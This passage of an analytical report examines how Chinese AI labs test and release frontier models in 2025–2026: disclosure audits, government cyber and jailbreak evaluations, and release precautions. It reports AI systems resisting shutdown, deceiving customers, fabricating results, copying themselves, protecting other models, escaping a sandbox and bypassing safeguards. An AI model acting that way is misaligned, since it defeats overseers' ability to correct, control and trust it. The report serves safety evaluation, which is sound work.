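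DeepSeek earned two of the points for explaining where its synthetic data (text that other models generate) came from and what it was for, and the other two for describing how it filters data and why. It got no points for explaining how it acquires data, though it had mentioned web pages, e-books and licensed material. The scorers couldn't tell whether it had collected the e-books itself or taken them from an existing dataset, and it had left out some of the data used to train its V3 model into R1. DeepSeek also missed a point because it hadn't named its web crawler. Someone had asked for the name on the code-sharing site GitHub and got no reply.

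Moonshot's main safety measure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was to remove cyber-related material from its training data. To judge a measure like that, outsiders would need to know what the filter looked for and how much it missed. DeepSeek has described its own filtering in general terms, saying that it uses filters to remove hate speech, pornography and violence and combines automated with manual review. Stanford's scorers gave DeepSeek credit for the method and the purpose but none for how it carries the filtering out. If a developer described its removal of hacking data in the same level of detail, outsiders would have to take its word for the result.

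### Testing that stays inside the company

All these audits could miss tests that a company ran but didn't publish. SemiAnalysis and the Future of Life Institute both concede this, and there is some evidence that companies do test without publishing. The most direct evidence is the September 2025 report of DeepSeek's internal evaluations for frontier risks, but nobody outside the company can check it.

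DeepSeek's work on R1 is better documented. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the company's technical papers contain a figure showing that jailbreaks succeeded against its model at up to three times the rate for comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. The figure is credible partly because it is unflattering, and outsiders can check it by downloading R1 and trying to jailbreak it. But the paper came out months after the model's release in January 2025, so it can't show that DeepSeek ran the comparison before launch. And if the risk control system runs on DeepSeek's servers, it doesn't cover downloaded copies.

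Alibaba has described its safety work in more general terms. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the company published a report on its red-teaming, its content-screening tools and its alignment measures, which are meant to make a model behave as people intend. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and one in the company's security team. Alibaba therefore probably tests its models, but outsiders can't learn from these descriptions what it found in any particular one.

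ByteDance has recently given more detail about its safety staff. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, announced a separate department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Seed moved its Responsible AI team and some of its chat-model staff into the department, which will set rules for model behaviour, build safety evaluations and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese labs had mostly left such work to company-wide security and compliance departments. The state-backed newspaper The Paper called Seed the first Chinese frontier lab to set up a separate department for it.

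Seed also plans to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and has promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed also gave a commercial reason for the work. It said in a recruitment post that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models on a large scale, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. If ByteDance believes this, the department may survive even if political support for safety weakens.

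Outsiders can confirm some of this from job advertisements and, in time, from published research, but they can't see how much computing power the team gets. More importantly, the reported duties don't include the power to stop a launch, and a safety team without that power might produce excellent evaluations that don't affect what gets released. Seed intends to work with outside evaluators, and the public could check their findings if ByteDance let the evaluators publish.

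ByteDance's new safety department is separate from the "AI data and safety" unit that the company reportedly formed two months earlier. The earlier unit grew out of a data team and mainly sources, generates and cleans training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its existence is therefore little evidence of whether ByteDance tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

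Safety research in China has also grown quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese output rose from about two papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 by mid-2026. These papers come from the whole country, including universities. The growth suggests that the companies could find people to run serious tests, so a lack of expertise is becoming a weaker excuse for not running them.

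### Are the audits too Western?

A second defence of the Chinese companies is that the audits judge them by Western expectations. US developers have built their reputations partly on voluntary frameworks and long safety reports. Chinese developers answer first to regulators, under what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a system of mandatory registration and testing. A company that has satisfied those regulators may see little reason to publish its safety work for foreign readers too.

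The Future of Life Institute takes this argument seriously. It gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain and admits that a fair comparison is difficult. It thinks the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect different regulatory expectations. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2025) also praised Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting, which they thought gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

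This defence works better for some indicators than for others. Local law and custom may well affect whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, but they don't affect whether a model can find an exploitable flaw in a bank's software. Official testing also can't make up for what companies don't disclose about dangerous capabilities, because as of June 2026 the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed frontier AI risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba had themselves promised more transparency in December 2024.

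US companies disclose safety work partly because the law requires it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. This legal difference explains some of the gap in disclosure between the two countries, and Chinese labs might publish much more if their government required it.

### Why private tests reassure so few people

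Even if all nine companies test thoroughly in private, outsiders would learn little, because the value of a test depends on how hard the evaluators tried to find a model's abilities. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so Anthropic and Meta test variants with the refusals removed and give their models software tools. If a company doesn't publish its methods, outsiders can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or the evaluators failed to find it. They also can't tell whether a bad result delayed the release.

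When labs don't disclose their safety work, they make open-weight models in particular harder to use safely. A business that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines has to supply its own filters, and it would build better ones if it knew the model's weaknesses.

Published results require some trust too. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside evaluators. But if a specific published result is wrong, someone else may be able to show it. Chinese developers have barely used the advantage that releasing weights gives them here. If they also published their tests, anyone with enough computing power could rerun them on the same model, which outsiders can't do with the weights of Claude or GPT.

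Outsiders can also test models themselves. The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Even without the developer's cooperation, such tests can show how a released model behaves, but they can't show what the developer knew before launch. If the weights are already public, the results also come too late to influence the decision to release them.

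## What tests and recorded misuse show about released models

Government institutes, universities and safety groups have tested many of the Chinese models released since 2025. Several had weak safeguards against misuse, and leading US models usually did better when testers compared them. Models from both countries have done badly on tests of whether a model deceives people or resists being switched off.

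### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. In July 2026 they jointly tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights.

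K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the test networks or trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The testers did not report how often K3 refused requests or compare its safeguards with those of US models. They switched off the US models' service filters to measure their full capabilities, so the US scores don't show what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

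The risk from weak safeguards depends on what the model can do. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had managed six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company system by itself if someone directed it to do so and gave it a way in. A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and its designers had built in a path for the attack.

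The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run an attacker's code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 was therefore well behind the US leaders but a better attack tool than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

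UK AISI also tested DeepSeek's safeguards and found that users could get past those on cybersecurity with almost no effort, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The finding shows how easily someone could get an answer, but measuring how much the answer helped an attacker would require a separate test.

### US evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models

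CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they lagged behind US models in both security and performance. It warned that the security shortcomings could put developers, consumers and US national security at risk. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

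CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published on 8 July 2026, contains the most detailed public results on safeguards. It compares GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and US models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the results were mixed.

*Cyberattacks.* GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI sent it, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. Training seems to have made its refusals depend more on malicious wording than on how dangerous the work is. Any developer would find this hard to fix, because a defender testing a company's own systems might give the model the same task.

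GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the US ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some may have been useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

*Hijacking.* An AI agent is a program that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed US models.

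CAISI tested the two countries' models under different conditions. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as a business that had downloaded the weights might. It tested the US models with the filters their developers provide to the public. This comparison shows what a user could get in each case but can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI did. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might have performed differently.

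The results probably understate the risk from downloaded copies, because CAISI did not remove the models' trained refusals, as someone with a downloaded copy could. CAISI is also part of the US government, China's main rival, and its request sets for cyberattacks and biology are private, so nobody else can repeat those tests exactly. However, its favourable findings about GLM-5.2 make bias less likely, and a Chinese organisation has found a similar gap between the two countries' models.

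### Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI has tracked Chinese and foreign models since 2025 on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It gives each model a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index combines how capable a model is in an area with how safely it behaves there. A model's index can therefore rise because its safeguards got worse or because it became more capable while its safeguards stayed the same.

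Concordia AI's first report tracked the highest index that any model had reached so far. Over the previous year, this maximum had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Because a running maximum can never fall, these figures would miss any improvement in the typical model.

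The results for individual model families are more useful for comparing developers. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, including for cyberattacks. Concordia AI agreed with CAISI that leading US models were safer, but found that some Chinese developers had improved before the wave of cautious releases in the second half of 2026.

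In May 2026 Concordia AI published its first-quarter report, which found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the headline in its *AI Safety in China*. A developer can reduce misuse by teaching a model to recognise and refuse certain requests. Loss of control is harder to reduce through training because it can arise during an ordinary task that nobody would want the model to refuse.

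The August update was more alarming. Risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The May and August reports could both be right, since safeguards can improve while abilities grow even faster. But Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July, and part of the increase may come from changes in how it measures risk. The two sets of figures can't reliably show a trend until the effect of those changes is separated from any real increase in risk.

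### Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparison

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models against the yellow and red lines of the framework it had written with Concordia AI. In its July 2025 report, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone, below the red lines. That is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the laboratory helped set the lines, and much more capable models have come out since.

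The laboratory has since made its tests harder, for instance by adding 17 complex scenarios to its cyberattack benchmark. It found that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better at persuading and manipulating people than earlier models. It also found that training on data that was only 1% to 5% bad could make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. This matters especially for open-weight models, because a company that downloads an honest model and trains it further on carelessly chosen data could make it less honest without noticing, whatever tests the original developer had run.

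### Shutdown tests of two DeepSeek models

In 2026, two Chinese safety groups tested whether a DeepSeek model would let itself be switched off. Their headline figures are almost identical, so they are easy to confuse.

Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 between 4 and 25 October 2026 and published its results on 26 October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. Concordia AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 came out on 25 November.

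The table includes a test of an older US model, OpenAI's o3, from Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*.

| Tester | Model | Condition | Trials in which the model interfered with its shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Without the provider's filters | 40% |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | With the provider's filters | 12% |
| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was coming | 39% |
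| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told to allow the shutdown | 2.56% |
| Palisade Research | OpenAI o3 | Not told to allow the shutdown | 79% |

Someone who runs a downloaded copy of the model should expect behaviour closer to Concordia AI's 40% figure unless they add their own filters. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Concordia AI also found that the model had only limited abilities to copy itself or deceive people. The model is therefore less dangerous than one would assume from the 40% figure alone, because it resists shutdown but can't do much else to stay running.

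Fangcun AI gave the model a series of maths problems and warned it that the next one would trigger its shutdown. The large drop when Fangcun AI told it to allow the shutdown suggests that it was mostly trying to finish its work. The researchers said the result did not mean the model was consciously trying to avoid being switched off. An operator might find this reassuring, but only if someone remembers to include the instruction, and 2.56% is still a lot for a system that many people use every day.

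Fangcun AI also found that the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. In other trials, the model got around restrictions in ways that a check after the task might not reveal. But it did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in tests involving blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit orders to allow a shutdown. According to The Straits Times, Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

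These tests used different models and tasks, so the table can't show which model is safest. US models varied widely in Palisade's tests. Three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown even after Palisade told them to allow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when told to allow it, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted at all. All of these models date from 2025. On this kind of test, how a developer trains its models seems to matter more than which country it is in.

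### Deception by Chinese agents

Reuters reported on 29 September 2026 that it had identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them. Its reporters examined more than 200 documents and spoke to a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry for the article, which The Straits Times carried as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many of which the researchers had designed to provoke failures. Some of the agents used a Chinese model but were built or operated outside China.

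In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had AI agents bid for simulated customer contracts. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 each made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. That increase must be on a different measure, since adding 20 points to 84% or 88% would exceed 100%. US models did similarly in the same test.

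Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents running on both Chinese and US models guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting failure. The researchers distinguished this from hallucination, in which a model invents something and presents it as fact, because these agents had information showing that the task had failed. In an older experiment at Fudan University, which also tested US and French models, an agent running on an Alibaba model learned that it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment without being told to.

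A US study also found no difference between American and Chinese models. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7. All seven acted to protect another AI model from being shut down, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a US safety organisation, told Reuters that the Chinese cases were the same warning signs US labs were seeing, but in less capable systems. He didn't consider them particularly dangerous yet. He expected agents' misbehaviour to become more competent and harder to handle as they improved.

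### Kimi K3 leaves its test environment

In August 2026 the US security firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped from a sandbox built by UK AISI, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside information during a test. Frontier Security expected that other strong reasoning models with similar access could also escape.

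OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an incident database entry, attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and reports that K3 reached the internet without causing direct harm. The escape is therefore evidence about the sandbox as much as about the model. But K3 did use the flaw, and a cautious developer would want to know that before giving such a model access to real systems.

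Reuters found no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped to the wider internet. Reuters may not have counted K3's case because the testers had left a way out. No publicly known incident in China compares with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese incidents might not be publicly reported.

### Recorded misuse: use or added harm?

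Criminals and spies have also used Chinese models in real attacks. In October 2026 CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported attacks in 14 countries that involved Chinese models. This shows that attackers find the models useful and that the problem isn't confined to one region, but not how many of the attacks would have failed, or never started, without them.

Some people will likely misuse any popular tool. Chinese models are cheap, and many legitimate businesses use them, so attackers would probably use them too, even if they were no better for crime than the alternatives. To estimate the added harm, an investigator would need to know what the attackers could do before, which other models they could have used, and whether the Chinese model did something essential or only saved them time.

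Graham Webster of Stanford explains why added harm is hard to demonstrate. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he argues that a threat depends on the user's skill and resources as well as on the model. When Anthropic used Mythos to find serious vulnerabilities, it also had expert staff and substantial computing power. An open release would make a decisive difference only if some attackers had the skill, computing power and motive but lacked a better model. Webster isn't sure that such attackers exist. He still thinks it reasonable to conclude that Chinese models already pose real risks of cyber misuse.

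His argument is strongest for sophisticated attacks on well-defended targets. Added harm seems more likely when the target is weak and the attacker has little skill, which are roughly the conditions under which K3 completed the simulated attack. Open weights could also add harm without giving attackers any new ability. If OpenAI or Anthropic closes an attacker's account, the attacker can switch to a downloaded model, which nobody can cut off. Evidence that attackers moved to Chinese models after losing access to closed ones would be more informative than a list of countries.

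### What a bad result reveals about the developer

A model may have weak safeguards because its lab never tested it, tested it badly, or found the weakness and released the model anyway. Tests of released models can't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI publishes far more about its safety testing than any Chinese developer, yet its o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, so a poor result doesn't by itself show that a lab neglected testing.

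But the biology results are harder to excuse in this way. CAISI found a large difference between US and Chinese models on biology questions, though filters on a hosted service probably explain part of it. Developers know how to make a hosted model refuse more of these questions. If a lab releases the weights of a model that answers them freely, it has either not checked for the problem or decided to accept it.

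Timing can sometimes narrow the possible explanations for a release. UK AISI and CAISI published their finding about K3's safeguards before Moonshot released the weights, so ignorance can't fully explain the release, even if Moonshot missed the weakness in its own testing. Moonshot may have reasoned that K3 was much less capable than the leading US models and would add little risk.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies do watch for dangerous behaviour. DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and said it had tightened access controls in response. Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had connected to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it. In both cases, the developers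 disclosed a problem that outsiders could not have seen.

Tests of a lab's successive models may be the best outside evidence of its effort on safety. More training usually makes a model more capable, but it doesn't reliably make the model refuse dangerous requests or accept being switched off. Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's October model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, which suggests that DeepSeek had worked on those problems, though it published little about how.

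## How models were released in 2025 and 2026

Until August 2026, Chinese developers usually published the weights of their open flagships at launch or soon after, and they did not cite safety as the reason for any delay. Z.ai broke this pattern with GLM-5.3. By early December, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax had each also taken some precaution with a flagship model, though the precautions varied.

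### Open releases before August 2026

DeepSeek set the example with R1 in January 2025. Inc. Russia notes that R1 came under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. Businesses could run R1 on their own machines, and cloud companies could sell access to it without involving DeepSeek. Someone whom DeepSeek had banned could therefore use the same model through a cloud company.

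Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the first model in its Qwen3.5 series, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*. DeepSeek also released the weights of V4, and CAISI ran a copy on its own servers for the tests it published in July 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got the model first, on 13 June, according to Dataconomy. Early access is a common way to sell subscriptions, so a delay between hosted access and open weights doesn't by itself suggest caution.

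Moonshot also offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before publishing its weights. It launched the service in mid-July and promised the weights by 27 July. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said it was using the time to work out technical details with open-source maintainers and with the partners that would run the model. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published the weights and a technical report on 27 July. It did so even though CAISI and UK AISI had published their finding about K3's safeguards four days earlier.

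The pace of releases stayed high after Z.ai's first precaution in August. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reported 16 Chinese models released in September, with DeepSeek and Xiaomi leading the count. One lab's two-week delay had not slowed the industry. The count is weak evidence about other kinds of caution, because it treats an update to a small model and a new flagship as equal and doesn't measure how dangerous each model is.

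### GLM-5.3: a delay for safety testing

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It planned to test and strengthen its controls in that time, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

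Z.ai had reason to be concerned. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the new model with GLM-5.2 and US models on three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym tests a model's ability to find vulnerabilities, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test its ability to turn them into working attacks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
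| ExploitBench (average score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as the two US models but was well behind them at exploiting what it found. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 was much larger on the two exploitation benchmarks, which are closer to what an attacker needs. These are the company's figures, but outside tests provide a partial check. The card lists scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and the British and American government testers had measured 24% and 32% on what appears to be the same set.

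In the card, Z.ai describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected. The speed may have surprised the company, but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Z.ai therefore created at least part of the danger it warned about. It could have left those tasks out of training, as Moonshot did two months later.

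Z.ai also tried to get existing software flaws fixed before the weights came out. It opened a public register of vulnerabilities that its partners had found with GLM models, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It offered to scan the code of any open-source project whose maintainers asked. On 18 August the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 projects, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them publicly and kept the rest under embargo.

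An embargo usually means the finder has told the maintainers privately and is giving them time to fix the flaw. But two weeks is a short time to repair hundreds of projects, and anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 afterwards could look for the same flaws. The register is poor evidence of what the model can do on its own. Four security teams submitted 2,106 of the findings, or 86%, and noze concludes that the numbers reflect a coordinated disclosure programme more than a model.

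Z.ai published the weights before the end of August, as promised. The model card shows about 410,000 downloads in one month and lists 37 quantised versions, compressed copies that need less memory. The card doesn't include any results from the safety review, and the technical report it lists for citation is about GLM-5, an earlier model. Outsiders therefore know that Z.ai waited, but not what it found or whether it changed anything. Z.ai had announced the length of the delay in advance, so it is also unclear whether a bad result would have extended it.

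Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It argued for publishing them anyway because defenders need open tools as much as attackers do. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the training data

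Moonshot used a different method for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus (the text and code from which a model learns) and from the reinforcement-learning environments, according to The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks that a program scores, and further training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model trained this way has read less about hacking and has had no direct practice at it.

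A model trained without cyber data can still learn a good deal about hacking from general coding. A programmer fixing a crash has to work out which input caused it, and an attacker looking for a way in does much the same. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro without cyber data but kept general coding, so the model could presumably apply its programming skills to security tasks. This probably explains why it still scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

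By Moonshot's own unverified figures, a similar version trained without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted version scored 9.5 percentage points lower and failed twice as often, 19% of the time rather than 9.5%. Neither comparison measures how much harder an attack became, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeded independently, two tries would raise an 81% chance of success to about 96%. In practice, the model would probably fail some tasks however often it tried, and on those tasks retrying would not cancel the effect of the filtering.

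Two models can also be close on one cyber benchmark and far apart on another. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.2 was within seven points of the leading US models at finding flaws but scored less than a third as high on ExploitBench. Moonshot published a single figure for a test that combined finding and exploiting flaws, so the filtering may have affected exploitation much more than the 9.5 points suggest, or hardly at all.

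K3.1 Pro still beat K3 on the test, so people who had downloaded K3 in July could get a more capable attack tool by switching. Moonshot knew how to build an even more capable one.

GLM-5.3 gives another reason to doubt that the precaution would last long. Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, and all of the gains came from post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. If a lab can more than double a model's exploitation scores that way, another group could try to do the same with Moonshot's weights. The group would need suitable practice tasks and enough computing power to train a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which rules out most criminals but probably not a government.

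Moonshot also made a cyber pledge that applies beyond this model. It said that it aims not to release "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but did not define "absolute frontier". If the phrase refers to the best model anywhere, Moonshot could publish anything up to the level of the strongest closed US models, which attackers can't download. Even K3 would have passed easily, since CAISI found it significantly below the leaders. If the phrase refers to the best open model, the pledge is much stricter and could prevent Moonshot from releasing an ordinary flagship. Either way, the limit, like DeepSeek's levels, rises whenever a competitor releases something stronger.

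Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and the eleven-day wait was probably routine. K3's weights had taken just as long, and Moonshot had attributed that wait entirely to technical preparation. Moonshot seems to have released the weights, because in December MiniMax compared its own model with Kimi K3.1 using speed measurements that SemiAnalysis had made on Nvidia chips. Those measurements would be hard to make without a copy of the model.

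### Hy4: defensive training only

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and tried to separate defensive from offensive cybersecurity more finely than Moonshot had. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company kept training material on identifying and fixing software flaws, but left out anything that would teach the model to write attack tools, get into a system or probe one for weak points.

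Defensive and offensive security work overlap. Finding a flaw is the first part of an attack, and companies hire specialists to break into their systems so that the flaws can be fixed. Tencent's filter should make Hy4 less useful to those specialists as well as to criminals. The filter's effect is even harder to judge than in Moonshot's case because Tencent published no score for an unfiltered version.

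Tencent reported on a wider range of tests. Its internal security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software or get around protections. The company also said that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent published no evidence for either conclusion and did not say what baseline it used for "higher" risks. But it was the first company in this group of releases to address biology, since Z.ai and Moonshot had cited only cyber risk to explain their precautions.

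Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and wanted to train and release models more responsibly. It had also disclosed in October that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent replied that its Hunyuan models were not responsible and promised stronger controls on agents' internet access.

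Tencent planned to publish Hy4's weights later, together with a report on its safety testing. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* gave a date within days of the launch. The report matters more than the date because it would let outsiders see how Tencent reached its two conclusions. Later that month, Ding and Anderson described Hy4's reduced cyber functions and referred to the model as released, but they did not mention a safety report.

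### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba is the only company in this group that withheld its flagship model's weights without promising to release them later. Ding and Anderson reported in November that the company had unveiled the latest version of Qwen without releasing its weights. This was presumably Qwen4-Max, which 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026) describes as having strict cybersecurity measures but does not specify them.

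Keeping Qwen3.7 closed leaves Alibaba with more control than any other step in this record. But the company had kept large models closed before, when nobody was talking about safety. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reported that Alibaba launched the larger Qwen3.6-Plus first and then opened a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After Qwen3.7, Alibaba announced an open Qwen3.8. Opening a newer and presumably stronger model so soon would be strange if Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7 closed because it was too dangerous.

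A closed flagship also suits Alibaba's cloud business, and the small open models attract developers who may later pay for the large one. Because withholding Qwen4-Max fits this strategy so well, it is almost no evidence of whether Alibaba is being cautious.

Alibaba's other step is better evidence that safety was its motive. Ding and Anderson list its recent models among those with reduced offensive abilities and improved defensive ones. A company that only wanted to sell hosted access would have little reason to weaken its product, particularly at a skill Z.ai was advertising with benchmark scores. Legal pressure could still explain the change, since the Ministry of Commerce had proposed its export ban in October. Alibaba would make a stronger case if it published what it had tested and what result would have allowed it to release the weights.

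According to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, Alibaba open-sourced a small model of the new generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is also permissive. The announcement, as IT之家 relays it, covers the model's speed, its skill as an agent and its use of long documents, but not safety testing. If Alibaba filtered the data for the whole Qwen4 family, the small model would have the same gaps as the large one, but the announcement does not confirm that it did.

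Small models can usually do less than large ones, which is a reasonable argument for treating them with less caution. Alibaba says this one matches the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash only in some abilities. However, a compressed copy runs on a single graphics card, while very few people own the hardware for a model with trillions of parameters. An unskilled attacker is therefore more likely to run the small model at home, where no hosting company can see how it is being used.

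### MiniMax M4: weights after outside review

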